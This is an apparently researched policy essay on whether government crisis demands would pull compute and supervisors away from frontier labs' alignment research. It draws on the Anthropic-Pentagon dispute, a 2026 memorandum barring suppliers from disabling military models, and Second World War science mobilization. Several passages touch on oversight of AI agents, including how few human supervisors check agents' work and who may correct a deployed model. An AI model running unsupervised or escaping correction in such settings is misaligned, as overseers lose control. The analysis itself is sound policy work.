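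So a lab can refuse the government's terms. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the Pentagon did not make it supply Claude without them. But its refusal did not stop the military from getting frontier AI for the restricted uses, because other labs would provide it. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's main competitors had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by late February, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work too. To keep a government from getting AI for some purpose, all the capable labs would have to refuse together.

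Replacing Claude took about six months, which would be far too long in a three-week confrontation. If the dispute had begun during such a confrontation, the Pentagon would have depended on Anthropic and had a much stronger motive to use the Act. Michael admitted that relying on a single model from any company had been a mistake. Models from several suppliers are already installed, so officials could now move at least some work from one to another in days. The next lab to refuse will therefore have less leverage than Anthropic had in February.

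The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is weaker evidence about compute. It concerned what the military could do with Claude, and the Pentagon did not ask for the chips Anthropic uses for research. A lab that loses its military customers has more compute left for other work, so in a crisis research may suffer at the labs that cooperate instead. The government still wants Anthropic's models, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has used Claude Mythos despite the dispute.

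### What Memorandum 11 prepares

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, while the dispute was in the courts. It gives agencies no new power to take a lab's chips or staff. Its purpose is to have models, computers and people ready, so that the government would need such a power less.

The memorandum gave White House officials 90 days, until September 3, to draw up a roadmap for providing all national security agencies with enough advanced computing power. The roadmap is supposed to include new high-security AI data centres and a range for testing AI on national security tasks. The memorandum also gave officials until October 3 to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside the government who would help when needed. Agencies had until the same date to change their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt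 the newest models from several suppliers.

The memorandum also directs the Energy Department to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission. Trump launched this programme in November 2025 to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of the department's national laboratories into a platform where AI agents can do research. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part that December. The Energy Department is well placed for military work because it runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons and employs many scientists with security clearances. In a crisis, these laboratories could run agents on their own computers, which would leave fewer tasks for the frontier AI companies. They would still need those companies' models and probably some of their engineers.

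The memorandum's bar on suppliers disabling models is its most direct response to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the policies to become contract requirements.

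Commanders have a good reason to want this bar, since a supplier that can switch off a model during an operation has a veto over it. But the bar also means that a lab that discovered a dangerous flaw in a deployed model could not withdraw the model or fix the flaw on its own. It would have to persuade officials, who might be reluctant to lose the model during a crisis. The memorandum does require military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. But the government would decide whether to make a correction, and its staff may know much less about the model than the lab does.

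By December 2026 the government had made its clearest progress with suppliers. The Pentagon had several on its classified networks, and OpenAI's and xAI's models had joined GenAI.mil at the end of August. There was no public sign of a finished compute roadmap or a working talent reserve. Officials could still have met both deadlines, because the memorandum does not tell them to publish the roadmap and only required them to "initiate efforts" on the reserve. Siskind (2026) is concerned in *China's Sputnik moment* that an earlier plan for a reserve stalled.

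Funding is another obstacle, because the roadmap's data centres depend on Congress for money. The stopgap law holds most programmes at the previous year's spending until December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Even with full funding, a large data centre approved in 2026 would not be ready for a crisis in early 2027. For now, if the US government suddenly needed far more compute, it would have to get most of it from private companies.

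### China's routes to civilian AI

The Chinese government has stronger legal powers over companies and has tried for longer to make civilian technology available to its armed forces. Xi Jinping made this policy, called military-civil fusion, a national strategy in 2015. It is meant to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA) draw on the research, staff and facilities of private companies and civilian universities, and to let civilian industry benefit from military research.

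The Chinese military's purchases suggest that the policy has had some success. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University, examined 343 of its AI contracts from 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, many of them young, rather than the state-owned firms that make China's weapons. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou at the same university, covers more than 2,800 contract notices from 2023 and 2024. The leading suppliers were still state-owned defence companies and military-linked institutes, but newer companies and civilian universities also won many contracts.

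These contracts give the PLA a wide choice of suppliers it already knows. Most are for particular products, such as autonomous vehicles or software for analysing intelligence, so they don't show that the PLA can use a leading lab's research agents. Public notices also omit secret purchases, which may be the most relevant.

The PLA often needs no contract to get AI models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights (the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model) of many of their strongest models. The PLA can download these models, retrain them and run them on its own secure machines. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the PLA had done this with an American model, Meta's Llama, to build a tool for military intelligence. The supplier of an open model cannot switch off a copy the PLA already has or impose new terms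 on it. Open models therefore give the PLA much of what Memorandum 11 is meant to secure through contracts, though not access to models that labs have yet to release.

Engineers may also be easier to call up. Sheldon and McReynolds described in 2015 how the PLA had organised militia units for cyber and information warfare from the staff of technology companies and universities. These units give the army a list of people and an established way to summon them, though members are not necessarily experts on frontier models.

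China's powers to compel companies and citizens go well beyond those in the Defense Production Act. Once the state has ordered mobilization, the 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law lets it requisition civilian property, and owners must comply in return for compensation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work even in peacetime. A Chinese lab could still delay or claim technical difficulties, but it could hardly spend most of a year fighting its defence ministry in court, as Anthropic has done. The government is not publicly known to have requisitioned a frontier lab's chips, so how smoothly this would go is a guess.

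Both governments could get models more easily than chips, and China's chip shortage is worse. State-owned telecom companies and local governments run many Chinese AI data centres, which gives Beijing some compute before it turns to private labs. But US export controls have restricted China's supply of the most advanced chips, so a lab that lost its best chips to the army would struggle to replace them.

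## Where the computing power for a crisis would come from

A government could get frontier AI models within days, but new chips take months to make and install. The supply of chips is therefore nearly fixed over a few weeks, and any the government takes must come from other uses. Premise 3 is that much of this computing power would come from alignment research. Whether it would depends on how labs divide their chips and whose work they would cut.

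### Who bears the cut

Let D be the amount of compute the government orders, A the amount alignment research had before the order, and s the displacement share. Alignment research then keeps

A − sD

A hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute. Customers use 55, capabilities research uses 40, and alignment research uses 5. The government orders 20 units, and the lab considers three ways to find them.

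| How the lab makes the cut | Customers | Capabilities research | Alignment research | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 55 | 40 | 5 | – |
| Every use gives up a fifth | 44 | 32 | 4 | 5% |
| Alignment research first, then customers | 40 | 40 | 0 | 25% |
| Capabilities research only | 55 | 20 | 5 | 0% |

Before the order, capabilities research had eight units of computing power for every one that alignment research had. A proportional cut keeps that ratio the same. If capabilities research supplies all 20 units, the ratio falls to four to one, though alignment research gains no computing power. If the lab cuts alignment research first, capabilities research continues at full speed with no alignment research alongside it.

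The effect on alignment research depends more on how a lab divides the cut than on the cut's size. An order for only 5 units would end alignment research if the lab took them all from that work, while an order for 40, shared proportionally across the lab, would leave it with 3. Small orders are riskier than they look because a lab can fill one from alignment research alone, without taking computing power from its customers or its next model.

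### How labs divide their compute

The split of computing power between research and customers is fairly well documented. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at $5 billion for research and development and about $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), so research took nearly three-quarters of the combined amount. By 2025 the two were roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference, or about 60% to 40%.

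Labs use only a small part of their research compute for the final training run, which produces the model they release. Epoch AI estimates this part at 9.6% for OpenAI and, among Chinese labs, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest goes to experiments and other development work, so a lab could give up much of its capabilities research without interrupting the training of its next model.

Figures for safety are much harder to find. In September 2026, Anthropic stated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that safety work used 6% of its research compute, the figure EconoTimes reported. The company also promised there to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers from the inside. If research still took about 60% of Anthropic's compute in July 2026, safety work used about 3.6% of the total (0.06 × 0.60). This estimate is rough because it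 combines a figure from one week of 2026 with a spending split from the year before, and "safety work" may cover more than alignment research.

It also depends on what a lab calls safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs publish an audited breakdown of their compute, perhaps every two weeks. A project would count as capabilities research if it made models more capable at all, even if it also made them safer. Much alignment research would therefore count as capabilities research, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a more useful product. In the paper's example, which uses made-up numbers, research with no real effect on capabilities gets 4% of the lab's compute, and another 7% sits idle as spares, machines under repair and new racks not yet switched on. A government could take idle chips without displacing any research,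 though labs keep spares to replace machines that fail.

If the rough Anthropic figures replace the invented ones, customers have 40 units of computing power, capabilities research has about 56 and alignment research has 3.6. An order for 20 units leaves alignment research with 2.9 if all three are cut in proportion, and with nothing if it is cut first. Taking all 20 from capabilities research raises alignment's share relative to capabilities by about half.

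On these figures, alignment research could supply at most 18% of an order for 20 units, so premise 3 as worded is false for an order that large, though it could be entirely true for an order of 3 units.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A lab's stated priorities are weak evidence of what it would cut. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Ten months later OpenAI had disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that its total compute budget never came close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders still repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the real share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

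Ordinary competition for chips inside a growing company, without any government order, left the alignment team with a small fraction of what OpenAI had publicly promised it. The sources were anonymous, and the 1% to 2% figure does not include other OpenAI teams that worked on safety. This is still the best-documented case of a frontier lab putting other uses of scarce chips ahead of alignment research.

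Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, it would have protected less computing power for alignment research than it seemed to. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip, at the end of 2023, and 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 total is about 21,000 chips, or little more than 1% of the 2025 total. A lab that promises a fixed amount of compute can therefore keep its promise while the share going to alignment research becomes very small.

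### What labs protect when chips run short

OpenAI has also shown how fast a lab can take chips from research. In March 2025, a craze for AI-made pictures brought ChatGPT a million new users in one hour. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, a post on the investor's blog UncoverAlpha, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had to borrow compute from its research division to keep up. How much of that compute came from alignment research is not public. Shortages sometimes affect customers too, and UncoverAlpha blames a similar one for five major outages at Anthropic in March 2026.

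A lab has strong commercial reasons to avoid taking computing power from its customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is about two dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute, including compute used for research that had not yet earned anything. Taking chips from customers would therefore reduce the lab's revenue the same day, while taking them from capabilities research may cause it to lose ground to rivals within months. Pausing alignment research would do no comparable commercial harm in the short run, though executives who care about it, or staff who would protest, might protect it anyway.

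Customers would plausibly keep their chips, and the research teams would share the loss. With the rough Anthropic figures, research would give up 20 of its 60 units, and alignment research would lose a third of its compute, falling from 3.6 units to 2.4. The displacement share would be only 6%.

Switching chips from alignment to military and cyber work would be quick. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns jobs to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several companies' data centres, and the same software could reassign the chips. But Anthropic rents most of them, so it may not get to decide how many it loses. In a stock-market filing quoted by Forlini, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its main suppliers and also its competitors, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

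Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, shows how much computing power an AI company could lose if one supplier withdrew. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Three months at that price come to $3.75 billion. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, so one supplier could withdraw well over a third of what the company pays for. The 90-day notice period is too long to matter in a three-week confrontation, but a priority order could redirect a supplier's chips much sooner. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the government's stronger power to allocate resources might suit a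 time of conflict.

### Whether alignment research is too small to take

If the military wanted a fifth of a lab's compute, alignment research would have too little to supply it, which is a good reason to doubt premise 3. On the Anthropic figures, capabilities research has about 16 times as much compute as alignment research, and a lab can stop capabilities experiments just as easily. If managers under pressure halted whatever research jobs they could, about 94% of the loss would fall on capabilities research. Alignment research would suffer badly only if somebody chose to cut it, or if it were the only work that nobody protected.

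The compute that AI research agents use for alignment is smaller still. In the same week of July, AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes. If agents used the same share of the safety compute, that came to 0.7% of all research compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The agents' safety work would then take about 5,000 chips, too few for anyone to commandeer a lab to get them.

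But many crisis missions are small too. A network break-in that costs $168 does not need a fifth of a lab's computing power. Anthropic's safety work as a whole, at 3.6% of the same fleet, would have about 43,000 chips, which is plenty for a large cyber campaign. If a lab wanted to help the same afternoon and disturb as few people as possible, those chips would be an obvious source because they serve no paying customers.

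Most of the world's AI chips are outside the frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at around 20 million H100 equivalents and OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, which suggests about 14 million H100 equivalents there. An order for a fifth of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 would have been for about 240,000, less than 2% of the US total. If the US government spread that order across every data centre in the country, each lab would barely notice.

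Getting computing power from outside the AI labs would be hard to do in a week. The government would have to deal with many owners, and it would need copies of the models on machines it considered secure enough. The labs already have the models and people who know how to run agents, so officials in a hurry would probably start there and move the work elsewhere later. The loss to alignment research would then be large but temporary.

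### How fast new chips could fill the gap

The supply of computing power is growing quickly enough to matter in a long crisis. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in raw compute at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, a lab that lost 20 of its 100 units would be back to 100 in about three months, provided it kept getting its usual share of new chips. The capacity to run agents grew faster, by 4.6 times, so it would recover in less than two months. Capacity for the agents' experiments, which mostly involve training models, would take longer to recover. The lab would still be behind where it would have been without the diversion.

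The new chips already have buyers, though. The supply of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, according to a rough estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A lab would therefore be tempted to use new chips to serve customers before replacing the computing power that alignment research had lost. Labs also cannot easily order more chips for a crisis. Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure, and part of that capacity does not start until between 2028 and 2031.

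### Supervisors

Alignment research needs people as well as chips, and a shortage of people may limit it first. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 1,200 agents but only 20 supervisors, who can each keep track of 50, so it can run 1,000. If a government takes a tenth of the chips, enough remain for 1,080 agents, and the lab can still run 1,000. If the government borrows five of the supervisors instead, the lab can run only 750, a fall of a quarter. The displacement share would be zero in that case, because it counts only compute.

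Labs publish little about how many people supervise their agents, so outsiders can't tell whether supervisors or computing power is scarcer. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes both talent and compute at the frontier labs as scarce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a suggestive trend at OpenAI, where researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled roughly every month. The number of researchers has surely not grown that fast, so either each of them is checking far more work than before or a good deal of it is going unchecked.

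Agents can do some of the checking, as the second agent did in Anthropic's August study. A lab that trusted their reviews could run more agents per person. Agent review works best for enforcing clear rules, and a subtle alignment result could take people as long to check as the AES attack did.

The loss of a supervisor also lasts longer than the loss of a chip. A returned chip can be used immediately, but a supervisor who has spent four months on a cyber mission may decide to stay there, and one who returns has to catch up on the research. A lab can't hire a replacement within weeks, because few people have done this work before. So even a government that used only its own chips could set alignment research back by asking for a dozen experienced supervisors.

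### Attacks on data centres and a war over Taiwan

War can also destroy chips or stop new ones arriving. Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf on March 1, 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises on data-centre reliability, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size.

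The publicly known effects of Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres were civilian. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes failures in banking and payment services. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. There is no public sign that a frontier lab lost research machines. The strikes show that an enemy will treat data centres as targets, but they are weak evidence of how many chips the labs would lose in a war.

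In the displacement model, an attack that removes L units raises the total loss to the lab's own work from D to D + L. Alignment research then keeps A − s(D + L), where s is now its share of the combined loss. If the invented lab lost 10 units to an attack on top of the 20 it owed the government, a proportional cut would leave alignment research with 3.5 of its 5 units. Damage to other companies would matter too, because their customers would look for capacity elsewhere. Most of the labs' chips are in the United States, far out of range of the drones that hit the Gulf, but a great power has longer-range missiles and could also try sabotage or a cyberattack on the power supply.

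By contrast, a war or blockade around Taiwan would leave every installed chip running but could stop nearly all new ones, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. The labs' plans depend on new chips. At growth of 2.6 times a year, a lab with 100 units expects to have 120 after about ten weeks. If deliveries stopped, the lab would be 20 units short of its plans by then, as much as the government's order would take, and the gap would keep widening. Chips that TSMC had already shipped but nobody had installed would delay the shortage, and TSMC's factory in Arizona could cover a small part of it.

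This shortage would also affect capabilities research, so alignment research would not necessarily fall further behind. But a government could no longer tell a lab that its chips would be returned or replaced by the spring. Each installed chip would be worth more to the army and to the lab's customers, and the lab would have to decide every month whether it could spare any for alignment research.

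## What happened to research when governments mobilized science in the 1940s

In the Second World War, trained scientists were often scarcer than money, and several governments moved them to military problems within months. The nearest parallel to alignment research in the 1940s is the work many scientists were doing that had no quick military use. Historians have traced who left that work, what drew them away and whether it recovered. Their findings are the best historical test of premise 3, that much of what a government takes in a crisis would come from alignment research.

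### How the United States recruited its scientists

In June 1940, as Germany was defeating France, the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt a committee of civilian scientists to work on new weapons. Roosevelt agreed at once. A year later the committee became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

The committee began with eight members and no laboratories. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the committee bought research from universities and companies by contract, which the US government had rarely done outside agriculture. Each contract stated a problem and a date for the final report, and let the researchers choose the method. Officials could review a project within a week. Scientists usually started work on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before the contract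 was signed.

OSRD spent $6.2 million in its first year, counting the original committee, and $142.5 million in its third. By the end it had spent $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 prices) on more than 2,500 contracts. This was at least ten times what the whole government had been investing in research before.

Scientists were harder to find than money. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Those figures count everyone who took part, so they don't show how many had given up their own research entirely. The government had recruited these scientists in 16 months of peace, mostly by asking. Scientists had friends and relatives in uniform, and many wanted to help.

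Companies bargained harder. The committee was asking them to "take their best men off their own problems", according to an official history quoted by Gross and Sampat. Several companies refused to sign until the government let them keep the first right to patent what they invented.

OSRD chose contractors that could start quickly because they needed the fewest new staff and the least new equipment. This was sensible in a hurry, but it sent the work to places whose scientists were already busy with something else. Medical researchers likewise turned from peacetime diseases to those that were putting soldiers in hospital. The agency's leaders knew they were giving up basic research. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, later wrote that the time for such research is before a crisis.

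The American case supports a version of premise 3 as it applies to people. The government took most of the leading physicists, and they came largely from ordinary physics research because there was nowhere else to get them.

### Radar and the atomic bomb

Military projects also competed with each other for physicists, and radar projects recruited them first. In November 1940, OSRD's predecessor opened a radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with about 20 scientists. The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. Radar could soon help shoot down bombers, and much of the basic science was already known.

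Nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb, looked much less useful in 1940. The committee's leaders disagreed about whether it had any military relevance. The programme cost only a few hundred thousand dollars even after an independent panel of physicists recommended a stronger effort. It grew quickly once British and American results made a bomb look feasible, and again after Pearl Harbor. By April 1943 OSRD had committed $19 million to fission, compared with $28 million for radar.

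By then many of the people the bomb project's leaders wanted were working on radar. Robert Bacher and Luis Alvarez, for example, worked at the MIT laboratory before they went to Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed and built. Each move took an experienced physicist away from the radar programme.

Bush's main test for a project was whether it would help win this war. He put the bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it had a better chance of being ready in time. OSRD still paid for a great deal of fundamental research on fission, although nobody could promise a result, because the possible gain was enormous and Germany might build a bomb first.

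Alignment research could find a sponsor in the same way if commanders believed that an unreliable model might lose them a battle. Work on models that nobody has built yet would be harder to justify.

### What the wartime programme left behind

Some of the diverted scientists founded fields that outlived the war. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat trace the long-run effects of the wartime funding, using data on every invention that OSRD funded. They compare places and technologies where OSRD paid for many of the inventions with those where it paid for few, before and after the war. If the two groups were on similar paths beforehand, a later gap between them is evidence that the funding mattered.

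The gap was large enough to change where Americans invented things. Places that received OSRD funding became centres for the technologies it supported, with more new high-tech companies and more jobs in them. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, a quarter of a century after the agency closed. Gross and Sampat attribute this to clustering, in which researchers and firms settle near others in their field, which attracts still more of them. The funding itself was concentrated, with ten states receiving 90% of it.

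The study also finds that the war permanently shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies OSRD had funded, such as electronics. Other fields therefore ended up with a smaller share of the country's inventions than they would otherwise have had, though not necessarily fewer inventions.

Comparisons between places are also weaker because people can move. When a physicist came to Boston to work on radar and stayed, Boston gained a researcher whom another university would otherwise have employed. The study is strong evidence that wartime money built lasting centres of research, but weaker evidence of how much the country lost elsewhere.

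Some research that didn't help the war effort proved useful afterward. OSRD supported an attempt to synthesize penicillin but ended it once factories could grow enough of the natural drug. The chemists' findings helped others develop important new penicillins in the 1950s. Chloroquine, also a product of OSRD research, arrived too late for the troops but became one of the main malaria treatments after the war.

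### The aeronautics committee and the jet engine

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the civilian agency that became the core of NASA in 1958, is an example of what can happen to long-range research inside one organisation. It had built its reputation on fundamental research on flight, using wind tunnels that few others could match.

In the summer of 1939, Roosevelt approved a plan that would put the NACA under a joint army and navy board in an emergency. The historian Alex Roland writes in NASA's *Girding for War, 1936-1941* that everyone involved understood that the NACA would then test and refine military aircraft and abandon long-range research until the emergency ended.

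The armed forces never had to use their new power, because the NACA voluntarily put their requests first. In late 1940 its research director, George Lewis, reported that urgent military problems had already displaced about half of its fundamental research. A year later, just before Pearl Harbor, 71% of all its work was on specific military projects. In 1943 Lewis told Congress that the figure was 100%. Roger Launius doubts in NASA's *A Wartime Necessity* (2024) that it was quite that high, but agrees that a large majority of the work was for the military. Most of the change therefore happened before the country entered the war.

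The military benefited from this research. NACA engineers found ways to raise the speed of a prototype fighter, the P-39, by about 16%, although the heavier production model never reached the 400 miles per hour the army wanted. They did similar work on 23 aircraft, and Launius notes that a 10% gain in speed was often enough to outrun an enemy.

Some of the NACA's best-known wartime successes began as peacetime research. In 1927 it started work on icing, which makes aircraft heavy and hard to control. The low-drag wing of the P-51 Mustang also came from years of earlier study. Joseph Chambers, who later ran one of the agency's wind tunnels, told Defense Media Network that its most important contribution was the facilities and expertise the country had already paid for. The NACA was relying on earlier research, and it knew that it would run out of findings to apply if nobody produced new ones.

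#### Did war work cost the United States the jet engine?

The NACA's worst failure was on the jet engine. Germany flew a jet aircraft in 1939 and Britain in 1941, while the United States had to start from a British design. Most of the mistakes came before the war work and so cannot be blamed on it.

In a 1923 study published by the NACA, the government physicist Edgar Buckingham calculated that a jet engine would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine at the speeds then expected, around 250 miles per hour. He was right about those speeds, but aircraft got faster, and he had also assumed that a jet engine would be as heavy as an industrial turbine. In June 1940, after Germany had already flown its first jet, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences rejected gas turbines for aircraft, mainly because of their weight.

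Launius gives four reasons for the failure that historians of the NACA have proposed:

- Engine manufacturers did most of the research and preferred to improve the engines they already sold.
- No American engineer saw the promise of combining a compressor and a turbine, as Frank Whittle did in Britain and Hans von Ohain did in Germany.
- The NACA was small and overworked, so jets looked like a luxury.
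- Its leaders, and the officers they served, failed to see what was coming.

Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, blames the agency's committee structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology, and neither explanation depends on a war.

But the war probably lengthened the delay. The NACA's two new laboratories opened just as the military was sending it a flood of requests, so they had little time for speculative research. The army had decided to fight with the engines already in production. Roland writes that when the NACA tried to join the army's long-term planning in the winter of 1942–43, officers politely advised it to stick to conventional engines.

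That advice kept the NACA out of most jet development, but the work continued elsewhere. The army gave Whittle's design to General Electric, and an American jet flew in October 1942. The country lost whatever its leading aeronautical researchers might have contributed, and nobody can measure that loss.

One abandoned NACA project survived. Eastman Jacobs, a leading engineer there, gave up on a new type of compressor after its blades broke in a test, wrongly concluding that the design was unsound. According to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter of a NASA history, his colleagues kept refining it. Their results later seem to have persuaded American manufacturers to use that type in jet engines. Jacobs had dropped the project on his own technical judgement, not under military pressure, and it recovered because his colleagues still had time to work on it.

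#### What the NACA recovered

The NACA went back to research after 1945 and, with the air force and industry, developed the aircraft that broke the sound barrier in 1947. But it never regained its old standing. Its share of federal research money had fallen from about 45% in 1940 to under 10% in 1945, because OSRD and the armed forces grew much faster. George Mead, a former vice chairman, complained that the military had turned the agency into "a service station for the Army and Navy".

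By 1944 the NACA received more money in a year than it had in total from its founding in 1915 through 1940. An average prewar year of its work would have taken about 4% of that budget, or somewhat more after adjusting for rising prices. The committee could have afforded to continue its old research, but it did not have enough engineers or free hours in its wind tunnels. It lost staff to the draft and to better-paid jobs in industry.

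If a government takes an AI lab's chips in a crisis and pays generously for them, the lab may similarly have more money for alignment research than ever but too few chips to do it.

### The Soviet nuclear physicists

The Soviet Union stopped almost all its research on nuclear fission after Germany invaded in June 1941. Igor Kurchatov ran a nuclear physics laboratory in Leningrad that was building a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. The laboratory's staff scattered within weeks of the invasion. Kurchatov joined physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov's group, which protected ships from magnetic mines, and by August he was doing this work at the naval base in Sevastopol. He later worked on tank armour.

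Demagnetising ships was a reasonable job for a physicist like Kurchatov in 1941. German mines were sinking ships, the German army was approaching Leningrad, and an atomic bomb was years away at best. The work also required a good knowledge of magnetism, which Kurchatov had.

One of his younger colleagues, Georgy Flerov, was serving in the air force when he noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin in April 1942, urging him to restart Soviet research. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the British bomb project, and historians disagree about how much Flerov's letter added.

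Stalin's government ordered the uranium research to resume in September 1942, and Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory in March 1943. The interruption officially lasted 15 months, but in practice it lasted nearly 21. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States.

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history in English, gives good reasons to doubt that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb 21 months earlier, in late 1947, without the interruption. Before the invasion, senior Soviet scientists had doubted that fission would soon have practical uses, so the programme might have stayed small even if it had continued. It was still modest after it restarted, and Stalin made it a top priority only after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima. Uranium was also very scarce until the Soviets mined more and seized supplies in Germany.

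Espionage also made up for some of the lost time. Holloway estimates that information about the American bomb saved the Soviet project one or two years, about as long as the interruption. A lab whose alignment research had stopped might catch up in a similar way if other labs had continued and published their results. It would not have this help if the crisis had stopped the work everywhere or made it secret.

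### Germany's order to halt slow projects

Germany came closest to a general ban on long-range work. In early 1940 Hermann Göring, who directed much of the war economy, ordered industry to concentrate on projects that would be finished that year or bring results by 1941. Germany's leaders expected a short war, so a weapon that would not be ready until 1944 seemed a waste of steel and engineers.

After 1945 many people blamed this and similar orders for the late arrival of German jets, rockets and radar. It is harder to tell how much work the orders stopped, partly because powerful organisations evaded them. The engine maker Junkers kept developing its jet engine and had one running before the end of 1940. The army's rocket programme at Peenemünde lost some of its priority for materials, but Michael Neufeld's *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995) describes how the army's leaders protected it,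 for instance by assigning it soldiers with technical training. Jets and rockets both reached the front in 1944, and technical problems and shortages of materials explain much of the delay.

Radar is a more likely case of real damage. German firms let their research on very short radio waves lapse, and were shocked in early 1943 when they examined a British radar set from a bomber that had crashed near Rotterdam. But many German specialists had also believed such short waves would be of little use. As with the American jet engine, a mistaken technical judgement and the pressure for quick results both discouraged the work, so it is difficult to say which did the harm.

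By the winter of 1941–42, the war had lasted longer than Germany expected. The army reviewed its fission project, decided that it would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and passed the work to a civilian research council. Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), stresses that the research continued on a laboratory scale and that the army's judgement was reasonable, since the Americans, with far greater resources, needed until 1945 to build a bomb. Other historians put more weight on the scientists' errors or on how much they wanted to succeed.

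These cases suggest that a ban by top leaders is less effective than its wording implies when a project has a strong patron, as the army's rocket program did. Research without a patron is easier to stop, and it is less likely that anyone will complain afterwards.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The radar laboratory took years to grow from 20 people to nearly 4,000, and each physicist it hired had to leave other work. An AI lab with enough free chips could start 4,000 copies of an agent in a day without taking any agents off alignment research.

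Premise 3 is weaker for AI than it was for physics. OSRD had to take physicists from physics because a chemist or a lawyer couldn't replace them, but a government that needs chips can take them from customers or capabilities research. Nothing in the 1940s suggests that a government would have to use up the alignment budget before drawing on those other sources.

The history suggests that managers may give up fundamental research even when no one forces them to. The NACA gave up half of its fundamental research before the United States was at war, and before the military had invoked its power to demand this. Its leaders regretted the loss, but fixing a faulty fighter plane was always more urgent than working on a theory of flight. An AI lab's executives would face the same choice, but they could reassign agents within hours, so the switch could be complete before anyone had debated it.

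An AI lab's human supervisors are its closest parallel to wartime scientists, because the lab can't copy them. If a government borrowed them, the experience of American physics in the 1940s would be a fairly good guide to what would happen to the projects they left.

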